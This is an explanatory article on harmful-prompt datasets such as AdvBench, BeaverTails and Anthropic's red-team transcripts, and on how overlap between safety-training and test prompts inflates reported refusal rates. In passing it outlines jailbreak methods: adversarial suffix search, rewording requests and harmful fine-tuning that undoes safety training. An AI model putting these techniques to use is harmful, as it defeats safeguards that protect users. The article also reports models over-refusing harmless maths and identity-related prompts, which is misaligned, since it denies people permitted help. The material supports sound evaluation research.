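# Harmful-prompt datasets used for both safety training and safety testing

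## How refusals are trained and scored, and how the prompts can overlap

A harmful-prompt dataset is a collection of requests that a language model should decline, such as a request for a scam script or for instructions to build a weapon. Well-known examples include AdvBench, HarmBench and the transcripts Anthropic released of people trying to provoke its models. Developers use these datasets to train models to refuse harmful requests. They also use them to test finished models, and publish the share of requests refused. The training and test prompts often come from the same source, so a high score may mean that a model refuses harmful requests in general, or only that it refuses requests like those in its training data.

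Researchers distinguish a behaviour, which is the harmful act somebody wants help with, from a harmful request, which is a particular prompt asking for that help. A direct request is a harmful request worded plainly. A jailbreak is wording or extra text that someone adds to a harmful request to get past the model's refusal.

### How a model learns to refuse

A newly pre-trained language model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Developers add refusal afterwards, in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples. In the simplest version each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, and training raises the probability of the refusal when that request comes in. A model that saw only such pairs would soon refuse everything, so developers mix in harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write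 the combined objective as

L = α · (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless requests paired with helpful answers)

The loss is large when the model gives the target answer a low probability, and training reduces this loss. The weight α is between 0 and 1. A higher α makes the model refuse more but may make it less useful.

In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, which for a harmful request is usually the refusal. A reward model learns to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers replace the learned reward with a fixed rule that checks whether an answer is harmful. All of these methods need harmful requests to train on.

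OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025) describes training for "safe-completions", in which the model gives as much help as the safety policy allows rather than always refusing outright. But a refusal is still nearly always the right response to the blunt requests that make up much of the public datasets.

### How evaluators score refusals

To score a model, an evaluator sends it each request, records the answer, has a judge label it, and calculates a rate over all the requests. The judge can be a list of words, a trained classifier or another language model. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that get a harmful answer, and evaluators use it for both direct requests and jailbreaks.

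The two rates add up to 100% only if the judge treats every non-refusal as harmful. Xue and colleagues used such a judge, which searched each answer for phrases like "Sorry, I cannot". *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) instead reports results from WildGuard, a classifier that labels refusal and harm separately, so an answer that isn't a refusal is not automatically counted as harmful. Some of the red teamers (people who deliberately search for a model's failures) interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) described answers that open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content anyway. Others had seen models respond to a dangerous question with fictional instructions that would not work. A judge that searches for refusal phrases would mislabel the first kind of answer as a refusal, and the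 right label for the second kind is not obvious.

A refusal rate is also hard to interpret without a measure of over-refusal, which is how often a model declines harmless requests. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 3 on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. ASR on the benchmark Sorry-Bench fell from 85.71% to 1.36%, but the fine-tuned model refused 95.75% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K. When the researchers replaced Alpaca with harmless requests worded like the harmful ones, ASR was 7.95% and the model refused only 0.99% of the maths problems.

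For this reason, evaluators add safe prompts that look dangerous. XSTest, a common choice, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. The large developers now report results for both kinds of prompt. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 gave harmless-response rates on harmful requests and over-refusal rates on benign ones, and OpenAI's 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra did much the same.

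### Five degrees of overlap

Training and test prompts can resemble each other closely or hardly at all. For example, developers might want a model to refuse help with petty rule-breaking and train it on a set that contains the request "Explain how to sneak a cat into a hotel that bans pets." The table lists five test prompts, from most to least overlap with this request.

| Degree of overlap | Test prompt | What it shares with training |
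|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | "Explain how to sneak a cat into a hotel that bans pets." | The whole text |
| Near-duplicate | "Please explain how to sneak a cat into a hotel which bans pets." | The text, with trivial changes |
| Same behaviour in other words | "Reception must not find out about my kitten. How do I get her up to the room?" | The act, but hardly any of the wording |
| Same upstream source | "Explain how to take a hotel bathrobe home without paying for it." | The list of hotel mischief from which both prompts came, with its topics and phrasing |
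| Same kind of prompt only | "Write me a fake doctor's note so that my gym refunds the fee." | Only that a model should decline it |

An upstream source is an earlier dataset whose prompts researchers copy, adapt or use to generate new ones for later datasets. Different degrees of overlap can occur together, since a single list may well contain near-duplicates of its own entries. Two people may also think of the same behaviour independently, so a shared behaviour does not prove a shared source. Researchers call a test in-distribution when its prompts come from the same source or process as the training prompts, and out-of-distribution when somebody collected or wrote them independently.

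The usual safeguard is decontamination, the removal of training prompts that match test prompts. It mostly deals with the top two rows of the table. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, defines contamination as the sufficient presence of a test sequence inside a training sequence, and treats detection as an approximate text search. The stated aim is to distinguish training text that derives directly from a test item from the source material the item came from. Under that definition, a training prompt and a test prompt from a common source do not count as contamination.

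Rewording also defeats text matching. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates", items that look different from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. They ran published decontamination methods on the pairs they found. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. All the methods together removed 10.87% of the duplicates for one programming benchmark and 0.57% for another. These figures are for programming problems and do not carry over directly to harmful requests, but a search for shared strings misses rewordings in both.

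*BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on cheating by AI agents, cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan of leakage in several scientific fields. One of the most common kinds of leakage in those fields was overlap through a shared source, where training and test samples came from the same source.

### Why overlap differs from leaked exam answers

Almost every prompt in a refusal test has the same correct response, a refusal. A model can therefore do well by learning which topics and phrases go with refusals, without memorising any of the prompts. This differs from contamination in a benchmark where each question has its own answer, because there memorising one answer doesn't help with the other questions.

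*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes a prompt as carrying two signals, its meaning and its surface wording. Safety datasets tend to use boilerplate refusals, and training ties this boilerplate to the surface wording of the harmful prompts. This is a way of thinking about the problem, not a measurement, but Xue and colleagues measured something close to it. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful request in their training set while keeping the rest of the wording. For example, a request about burgling an office filing cabinet became a question about legally retrieving documents from one. GPT-4o then rewrote each stripped request at three levels, each further from the original than the last.

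Before safety training, the uncensored Llama 3 refused 3.63% of the stripped requests. After training with α = 0.2, it refused 71.37% of them, then 70.56%, 64.26% and 45.38% at the three successive levels of rewriting. All of these requests were harmless, so the model could not have been reacting to harmful intent. Some of the refusals were probably indiscriminate, given the results on the maths problems. The fall from 71% to 45% is better evidence that wording triggered refusals, because the rate dropped as the requests moved further from the training text. If wording can trigger refusals of harmless requests, it can presumably do the same for harmful ones, and a test written in the style of the training data would then give an inflated score.

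Training on familiar topics in familiar phrasing may be enough for refusals, but reasoning benchmarks seem to require more. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, and accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Training on texts that were similar only in topic left accuracy between 65% and 69%. The model needed practice on problems with the same structure to improve on MuSR.

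The MuSR result is also relevant to the common practice of splitting one dataset into training and test parts. Accuracy rose as much on the unseen half as on the half whose duplicates were in training, but stayed at about 28% on a related benchmark. The model was near chance on that benchmark, so this is weak evidence that nothing transferred, and in a similar experiment with programming problems the gains carried over to a second benchmark. Holding prompts back guards against memorisation, but the held-back prompts still come from the same source as the rest.

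Task contamination, where a model has seen many questions similar to those on the test, is a better comparison than a leaked exam. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes it from contamination with the test items themselves. Its example is a model that has seen 10,000 school maths problems of one type, so that solving the next is closer to muscle memory than to reasoning. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that using knowledge of a test's format and subject in training is not malpractice, though it distorts comparisons. Among 56 models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 19 points on GSM8K for the same amount of computing. After the researchers fine-tuned all 56 on the same maths data, the gap shrank to half a point.

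Developers have good reason to train a model on known harmful requests, even if the same requests appear in the safety test. But the resulting score is misleading if someone uses it to predict how the model will respond to requests that were not in its training data.

### What overlap does to the reported rate

A simple formula gives the size of the effect. Let q be the share of test prompts that overlap with training, r_in the refusal rate on those prompts, and r_out the rate on the others. The reported rate is

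R = q·r_in + (1 − q)·r_out

Suppose that 40% of the test prompts overlap with the training data, and that the model refuses 98% of the familiar prompts and 70% of the unfamiliar ones. The published refusal rate is then R = 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.70, or about 0.81, which is 11 points above the rate on unfamiliar prompts. A reader relying on that figure would expect the model to fail to refuse about 19 of every 100 new harmful requests, when it would actually fail on 30.

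Rearranging gives R − r_out = q·(r_in − r_out). Overlap therefore inflates a score only if the model refuses familiar prompts more often than unfamiliar ones. If it refuses both equally often, R equals r_out however large q is, so proof of overlap does not by itself discredit a result. Overlap can also reverse a ranking. A rival model that never trained on anything like the test and refuses 78% of all harmful prompts would rank below the example model, which scores 81%, even though the rival is 8 points better on new requests.

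A high score R sets a minimum for r_out, because r_in cannot exceed 1. If R is 0.95 and q is 0.4, then r_out is at least 0.55 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.92. If q is 0.8 instead, the minimum falls to 0.75. But q depends on which of the five degrees one counts as overlap, and nobody outside the company can work it out for a model with undisclosed training data.

Measured refusal rates are also subject to chance. If a model refuses 95 of 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate is roughly 89% to 98%, using the Wilson method that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The textbook formula, based on the central limit theorem, works poorly for small tests with extreme scores. If a model refuses all 100 prompts, that formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty, while the Wilson interval is about 96% to 100%.

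Both methods assume that the prompts are independent. Bowyer and colleagues show that when items come in clusters, intervals that ignore the clustering are too narrow. Harmful-prompt datasets are prone to clustering. One practitioner in the interview study found that most entries in BeaverTails, a large public set, restated the same harmful actions, and another complained of similar redundancy in AdvBench.

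Testing on more prompts reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for overlap between training and test prompts. In the worked example, 81 refusals in 100 prompts give a confidence interval of about 72% to 87%, which excludes the model's 70% refusal rate on unfamiliar requests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals, and that 89% used a fixed set of test data. When a fixed test is public, there is plenty of time for its prompts to end up in later training sets.

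### Why researchers reuse prompts

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets, mostly PhD students and other academics. Ten of them had reused existing datasets, but this doesn't show how common reuse is, because the researchers deliberately invited people evenly from those who create datasets and those who reuse them. Some reused a dataset because few were available when they started their projects. One picked a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which allowed a fair comparison with their results. Writing a dataset from scratch gives more control but also takes more resources. The ten used the old prompts to build new attack datasets, to train or fine-tune models, and to evaluate them, so training and testing material is routinely mixed.

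To find interviewees, the researchers went through the top 100 results for "red teaming" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets. They stopped there because later results contained many duplicates of datasets higher up the list, which is a further sign of copying.

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 144 open datasets on language-model safety, published between June 2018 and December 2024. They cover harmful requests as well as social bias and other topics. Of the 43 datasets from 2023, 10 reused existing data, compared with 34 of the 59 from 2024. Ten of those 34 took all their prompts from older sets. Two datasets with different names and authors may therefore share a source, and a developer may train on one and test on the other without knowing about the shared source.

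Model developers used very few of the available open safety datasets. Röttger and colleagues looked at the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on a popular leaderboard in July 2024. Only 16 reported any safety results, and 11 of those used undisclosed data of their own. The 29 releases used just 14 open safety datasets between them, six of which appeared only once. The largest companies have since moved further towards private tests. OpenAI scored GPT-5.6 on difficult conversations modelled on real use because its older standard tests had become relatively saturated, according to the model's system card (2026).

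The open datasets used most often in the 2024 releases were TruthfulQA, which tests for falsehoods, in eight releases, and BBQ, which tests for social bias, in six. Among the five most used, only Anthropic's red-team transcripts, in three releases, consisted of people's attempts to get harmful answers from a model. QHarm, one of the newer test sets in the review, already took all its prompts from another Anthropic dataset.

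## Anthropic's red-team transcripts as training data and as a test

In August 2022 Anthropic released 38,961 transcripts of people trying to get harmful answers from its language models. Other researchers have since trained models on the prompts in these transcripts, built new datasets from them and used the collection as a safety test.

### How Anthropic collected the transcripts

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Between November 2021 and June 2022, the workers chatted with an AI assistant under instructions to "make the AI behave badly". They chose their own topics, one per conversation. At each turn they saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns.

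Four types of model powered the assistant, each in three sizes, and the workers did not know which one they were attacking:

- a plain language model, given one sample dialogue so that it would behave like a chatbot
- a prompted model, given 14 sample dialogues showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- a rejection-sampling model, which wrote 16 answers and showed the worker only the two that a preference model scored as least harmful
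- a model trained by reinforcement learning to get high scores from that preference model

The largest prompted model received 17,739 of the attacks, or 46%. The researchers needed that many because they used the workers' choices between that model's answers to train the preference model. Anthropic therefore used part of the collection for training from the start, and workers from the same pool tested the resulting models.

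After each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). By these ratings, about 35% of attacks succeeded. Reviewers also rated a sample of 1,000 attacks and often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. As a third measure, the preference model scored the assistant's answers for harmlessness.

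These measures gave different results for the models trained by reinforcement learning. Larger models were harder to attack according to the preference model's scores, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Ganguli and colleagues note that good scores were to be expected, because reinforcement learning had explicitly trained these models to score well on harmlessness. Although the workers wrote new attacks for every conversation, the preference model used for scoring had already been used in training.

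The transcripts are also less varied than you might expect from their number. Roughly 50 workers produced about 80% of them, and some workers reused a template, for example by asking for insulting terms for one group after another. Nobody asked for malicious code. Anthropic's own staff found a type of role-play attack that worked on the models but does not appear in the released data.

The release includes a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origin and proper use. The researchers state in it that they created the dataset "to analyze and address potential harms in large language models", and they suggest using it to build automated attacks and to assess ways of reducing harm. The datasheet does not set any transcripts aside for testing.

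### The preference data from the same project

Anthropic distributes the transcripts alongside a second collection that is easy to confuse with them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes this second collection, which is a set of comparisons. Each comparison contains a conversation so far and two possible next answers, with a label for the one the crowdworker preferred. The harmlessness part has about 44,000 comparisons from roughly 11,000 red-teaming conversations, since a typical conversation yields about four. The transcripts record whole conversations with a rating of the attack, and do not pair a better answer with a worse one.

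Bai and colleagues split their data into 95% for training and 5% for testing. But crowdworkers produced that data and the red-team transcripts through nearly the same task, partly against the same models, so a developer who trains on the transcripts and tests on the held-out 5% is still running an in-distribution test.

The preferred answers in the comparisons are often poor. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the answers that workers had marked as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the assistant declined or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to give a useful reply, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. By then developers had used the wider dataset, which also covers helpfulness, to train more than 200 models.

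Chehbouni and colleagues studied what such training teaches. They trained three small, older models that had received no extensive safety training, then tested them on XSTest, whose prompts were written separately. Models trained only on the helpfulness data refused at most 1.4% of the unsafe prompts. Those also trained on the harmlessness data refused between 44% and 63%, so the training affected how models responded to prompts from outside the dataset.

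However, the judge looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the models had also learned to apologise for not understanding the question. They refused 16% to 34% of the safe prompts too. The version of GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of safe prompts mentioning African Americans, but 20% of those mentioning older people. The researchers then removed every training record whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". GPT-2's refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 34% to 23%, and its refusals of unsafe ones from 61% to 49%. Some of the apparent gain in safety probably came from associating certain words with refusal, although the filtering also left less data to learn from.

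### Safety-Tuned LLaMAs

Anthropic advises against training dialogue agents directly on these data, because that would probably produce harmful models. A model that learns to imitate the assistant in the transcripts will also learn its harmful answers. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, avoided this problem by replacing the answers. They sampled 2,000 of the workers' questions and had GPT-3.5 turn each one into an instruction and write a safe response, usually a refusal. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA and another open model, Falcon, on 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca plus between 100 and 2,000 of these safety examples.

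Most of their tests came from other sources:

| Test set | Number of prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| I-MaliciousInstructions | 100 | Written by GPT-3, then checked by hand |
| I-CoNa | 178 | An expert-annotated dataset on hate speech |
| I-Controversial | 40 | Written by the researchers |
| I-PhysicalSafety | 100 | An existing dataset on physical dangers |
| Q-Harm | 100 | Bai and colleagues' preference data |
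| XSTest (early version) | 50 | Safe prompts that look unsafe |

None of the six sets comes directly from the transcripts. Only Q-Harm shares an upstream source with the training examples, since it comes from the same Anthropic project as the transcripts.

Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Accuracy on general benchmarks barely changed. Two of the researchers also compared answers to 50 of the I-MaliciousInstructions prompts without knowing which model had written them, and found the safety-tuned models safer, so the improvement was not limited to Q-Harm. Before safety tuning, 44 of the first 50 answers on I-MaliciousInstructions were unsafe. But with 2,000 safety examples, the model wrongly treated more than half of the harmless XSTest questions as dangerous.

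The main judge was more closely linked to the training data than the test prompts were. Bianchi and colleagues trained a small model on the transcripts to predict the crowdworkers' 0-to-4 ratings, so some of the judge's training questions also appeared in the safety examples. They argued that this should not affect the results, because the test sets came from a different distribution. That describes I-MaliciousInstructions fairly, but Q-Harm much less so. Because the judge was trained only on red-team conversations, it also rated answers to harmless instructions as harmful. Adding 2,000 helpful conversations to its training data fixed this without changing the pattern of safety results. OpenAI's moderation tool, which has no such link to the transcripts, also found less harm after safety tuning.

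The researchers also trained some models on the workers' original questions ("How do I...?") and others on the same questions rewritten as instructions ("Write a guide to..."). The models trained on questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than those trained on instructions. Both training sets covered the same behaviours, so the difference came from the form of the request. A test that used the same form as the training data would have missed this weakness.

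These results are now mainly of historical interest, because LLaMA and Falcon are several generations old and the experiments covered only direct requests, not jailbreaks.

### BeaverTails and its relatives

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned the transcripts into a much larger dataset. The researchers collected over 28,000 prompts from Anthropic's transcripts and one other collection, keeping only the question that opened each conversation and adding context where it was too short or incomplete. Alpaca-7B, a small model fine-tuned to follow instructions, then wrote several answers to each prompt. Crowdworkers labelled every question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, and separately ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

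The full version has 333,963 labelled entries but only 16,851 different prompts. This probably explains part of the repetition that a practitioner noticed in the interview study, and the templates in Anthropic's transcripts may explain some of the rest.

When a dataset repeats prompts, a random split can put the same prompt in both the training and test data. In the smaller version of BeaverTails, about three-quarters of the 7,774 prompts have exactly three answers. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 90% of the question-and-answer pairs to training and 10% to testing. For a test pair with one of these prompts, the chance that both other answers are also in the test data is only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the training data contain the same prompt. To avoid this, the developer has to split by prompt, so that all the answers to a prompt stay together.

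Even a careful split cannot make the test independent. *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a sibling dataset from the same Peking University group, also has separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on one dataset and testing on the other is better than testing on repeated prompts, but both come from the same research programme. Developers have also mixed prompts of this kind into training sets pooled from many collections, which makes the prompts' origin harder to trace.

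Some research uses BeaverTails at nearly every stage. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) presents a method for training a model on several preferences at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers split 10,000 BeaverTails examples into 80% for training, 15% for development and 5% for testing. In some experiments they also replaced the human labels with labels from two reward models, and used the same reward models to score the results. Ji's group had trained these reward models on the complete BeaverTails preference data, which in effect included the test examples.

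That was reasonable because the researchers wanted to know how well their method could satisfy a known set of preferences, and the reward models defined those preferences exactly. The scores do not estimate how the model would handle harmful requests from other sources.

### The transcripts as a public test

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a suite of five safety benchmarks from a Stanford group, made the transcripts a standard test. It lists one of the five, AnthropicRedTeam, with all 38,961 attacks. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B judge the answers, and the benchmark's result is the average of their scores. The suite's overall score is the mean of the five benchmarks. The group tested 24 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and newer models have since replaced all of them.

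A test that uses the whole collection leaves no separate transcripts for training. How much this matters depends on what counts as overlap. The 2,000 questions that Bianchi and colleagues used make up about 5% of the transcripts. If only those count, q = 0.05, and the inflation q·(r_in − r_out) cannot exceed 5 percentage points. For a model trained on all of BeaverTails, q could be as high as 0.43, if each of its 16,851 prompts came from a different transcript. If sharing a source counts as overlap, q is 1 for both models, so the reported score is r_in and does not directly measure r_out.

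It is also unclear which of Anthropic's collections the benchmark draws on. Kaiyom and colleagues illustrate AnthropicRedTeam with a question about robbing a convenience store, followed by one preferred and one dispreferred answer. The red-team transcripts have no such pairs of answers, and Bianchi and colleagues quote the same question as an example from the preference data. Kaiyom and colleagues also credit the attacks to domain experts and automated methods, but Ganguli and colleagues relied on crowdworkers whose expertise they did not know, and left automated attacks for future work. Anyone trying to remove test prompts from a training set would need to check both collections.

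Two other benchmarks from 2024 reuse Anthropic's prompts. ALERT takes most of its basic prompts from the transcripts, and SALAD-Bench combines questions from both Anthropic collections with material from AdvBench and other sources. A developer could therefore train a model on BeaverTails and report good results on three differently named benchmarks after testing it largely on prompts related to its training data.

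### Training, attacking and testing with the same prompts

More recent research also uses these data to undo safety training. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, and a small share of harmful examples can make the model stop refusing harmful requests. BeaverTails is convenient for simulating such an attack because over half of its answers are unsafe.

Researchers who develop a defence need harmful prompts to teach the model to refuse, to attack it through fine-tuning, and to test it afterwards. Vaccine, a 2024 defence that hardens a model during its original safety training, took the prompts for all three purposes from BeaverTails.

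The resulting bias could go either way. If the safety training resembles the test, the defended model will probably refuse more of the test prompts than it would of unfamiliar ones, which makes the defence look better than it is. If the attack resembles the test, the fine-tuning will probably do more damage on those prompts than elsewhere, which makes the defence look worse. A score on BeaverTails alone can't separate the two effects.

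In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) compared three defences, Vaccine, Lisa and SafeLoRA, with ordinary fine-tuning on the same tests. They still used BeaverTails for the attack, making up 5% or 30% of the customer's data, but measured safety on AdvBench and a benchmark based on companies' usage policies. This removes the direct link between the attack and the test. Their ASR counts any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, so they also had GPT-4o-mini rate a sample of answers from 1 to 5.

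They also found that researchers rarely test their defences on the same data. Of 24 defences published over the previous year, more than 60% were tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence was tested on. A reader therefore cannot tell whether one defence is better than another or only had an easier test. BeaverTails is still commonly cited in 2026. For example, *Suan* (2026), a paper on preference training for safety, cites it alongside newer refusal and over-refusal benchmarks.

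### The case for reuse

Anthropic released the transcripts to help others make models less harmful, and training a model to refuse the requests in them serves that purpose. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and that the full cost was at least ten times that. Few academic groups could pay for a similar collection. The nearest public equivalent at the time had about 5,000 conversations with much smaller models. A year later, Bianchi and colleagues still knew of no open instruction dataset designed for safety training, and they used the transcripts to build one.

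Before releasing the data, the researchers recognised that someone could use it to train a deliberately harmful model. They consulted academics and representatives of three companies, who generally favoured publication. The datasheet prohibits that harmful use but allows a developer to use the data for both safety training and testing safety measures.

Using the same red-team prompts for safety training and safety testing causes a difficulty that a reserved test set would have reduced. Anthropic hosts the dataset but has said it will not update it, so later users have to make their own training and test split and check it for overlap with BeaverTails and the other datasets built from the same conversations.

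## AdvBench and the datasets that copied from it

AdvBench is a list of 520 short harmful requests, worded as instructions. Its creators built it to test an attack method and did not divide it into training and test prompts for people building defences. Other researchers then used it for both training and testing, and copied parts of it into newer tests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that more than 5,700 papers cite AdvBench, HarmBench or one of their main derivatives.

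### Why researchers made AdvBench

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that searches for jailbreaks. It looks for a string of text that, when added to the end of a harmful request, makes the model start its answer by agreeing. The researchers wanted a single string that would work on many requests, so they needed many requests to try it on.

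AdvBench's harmful instructions began with 50 written by hand. Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open chat model without the usual refusals, generated the rest, ten at a time, from prompts that each showed it a random five of the 50. The AdvBench paper reports 500 instructions, but later papers count 520. AdvBench also includes 500 harmful statements that an attacker tries to make a model output word for word, though later papers usually mean the instructions by "AdvBench".

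Zou and colleagues chose requests that most models already refused. When they gave 388 of the instructions to commercial models without any attack, GPT-4 complied with 8.0%, GPT-3.5 with 1.8%, and Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 with none. AdvBench therefore works well for testing attacks, because nearly every harmful answer is due to the attack. It is less useful for comparing how models handle direct requests, since most refuse close to 100% of them.

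The researchers fitted one string to 25 behaviours and then tested it on 100 others. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the string worked on 88% of the 25 and 84% of the 100. They used the 388 instructions to test attacks on other models, including the commercial ones. Testing on separate behaviours shows whether a string works beyond the requests it was fitted to, but it gives defenders no agreed list of prompts to keep out of training. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) say in *HarmBench* that only one earlier evaluation of automated attacks had an official set of held-out behaviours. That was the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge (TDC), which some of them had helped to organise.

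### How repetitive the list is

A model that writes ten new examples at a time from the same 50 seeds will often repeat itself. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions. Mazeika and colleagues merged all requests for the same act, partly by hand and partly with software, leaving 58 unique behaviours, with an average of about nine requests each.

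Golchin and Wetter measured the repetition with sentence embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of how closely two vectors u and v align is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. Two vectors pointing the same way have a similarity of 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) point nearly the same way. Both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same.

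The researchers compared every request in AdvBench with every other. They called a request duplicated if its similarity to at least one other request reached a chosen threshold, and unique otherwise. They repeated this for thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99, because nobody has agreed on how similar two texts must be to count as duplicates. For comparison, they ran the same check on 520 random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The two sets had to be the same size because an item in a longer list has more chances to match another.

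At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench requests were near-identical to another request, and over 11% were duplicates even at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the maths problems.

That 11% is about 57 requests, close to the 58 behaviours in HarmBench's count, but the 57 includes only requests without a close match. A count of behaviours would also include at least one for each group of matching requests. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group at a threshold of 0.9, they had 207 left. Their method is also sensitive to wording, so it can keep two differently phrased requests for the same act that Mazeika and colleagues would have merged.

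The comparison with maths problems probably exaggerates the difference in content. AdvBench requests are short and often open with the same few phrases, which raises their measured similarity even when they ask about different acts. Golchin and Wetter knew this and picked an embedding model they expected to be less affected by it. But the 24 requests for bomb-making instructions are repetitive by any measure.

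### How repetition affects the margin of error

If a model refuses a share p of n independent requests, the standard error of its refusal rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a refusal rate of 95%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point for 520 requests, 1.5 points for the 207 requests that Golchin and Wetter kept, and about 3 points for 58 requests.

The right figure depends on how often a model responds in the same way to different requests for the same behaviour. Statisticians express this as a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the responses within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. For groups of equal size m, the effective sample size is

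n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 520 requests in groups of about nine, the effective sample size is 58 if the correlation within groups (ρ) is 1, and 520 if it is 0. At ρ = 0.5, it is about 104, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points.

The true ρ is probably below 1, because small changes in wording can change a model's response. When the automatic attack failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, a member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one, and nearly all then worked. Replacing "Generate instructions" with "Create a tutorial" was often enough. Mazeika and colleagues consider different phrasings of the same request worth studying, although they left them out of their count. So AdvBench contains more information than 58 requests would, but less than 520 independent requests would.

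The effective sample size matters when comparing models. If one model refuses 95% of AdvBench and another refuses 91%, the 4-point gap is about 2.5 times its standard error with 520 independent requests, and a reader could reasonably conclude that the first model refuses more. With an effective sample of 58, the gap is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

Repetition also gives some behaviours more weight than others. A model that complied with every request for bomb-making instructions but no others would lose 4.6 points, while one that complied only with a behaviour that appears once would lose 0.2. The difference reflects how often Wizard-Vicuna produced each request, not how dangerous the behaviours are.

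### Why a random split does not separate the prompts

A random split of AdvBench has the same flaw as a random split of BeaverTails, except that near-duplicates, rather than repeated prompts, end up in both the training and test parts. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 80% of the requests to training. For a test request from a group of nine near-duplicates, the chance that the other eight are all in the test part too is 0.2⁸, or about 3 in a million. Even if a test request has only one near-duplicate, there is an 80% chance that the near-duplicate is in the training part.

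Training on only a few requests reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (2024) used 10 AdvBench requests to train or validate a defence that writes a protective system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), and tested it on the other 510. If AdvBench consisted of 58 equal groups and the 10 were drawn at random, about 14% of the test requests would share a behaviour with one of them, so q in the formula for the reported rate would be 0.14. If the model refused 98% of familiar requests and 70% of unfamiliar ones, as in the earlier example, the score would be about 4 points too high.

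On the same assumptions, about a third of the original attack's 100 held-out behaviours would probably match one of the 25 used for fitting. This overlap barely changes the result. If the attack string worked on 88% of the matching behaviours, it must have worked on about 82% of the others to reach 84% overall.

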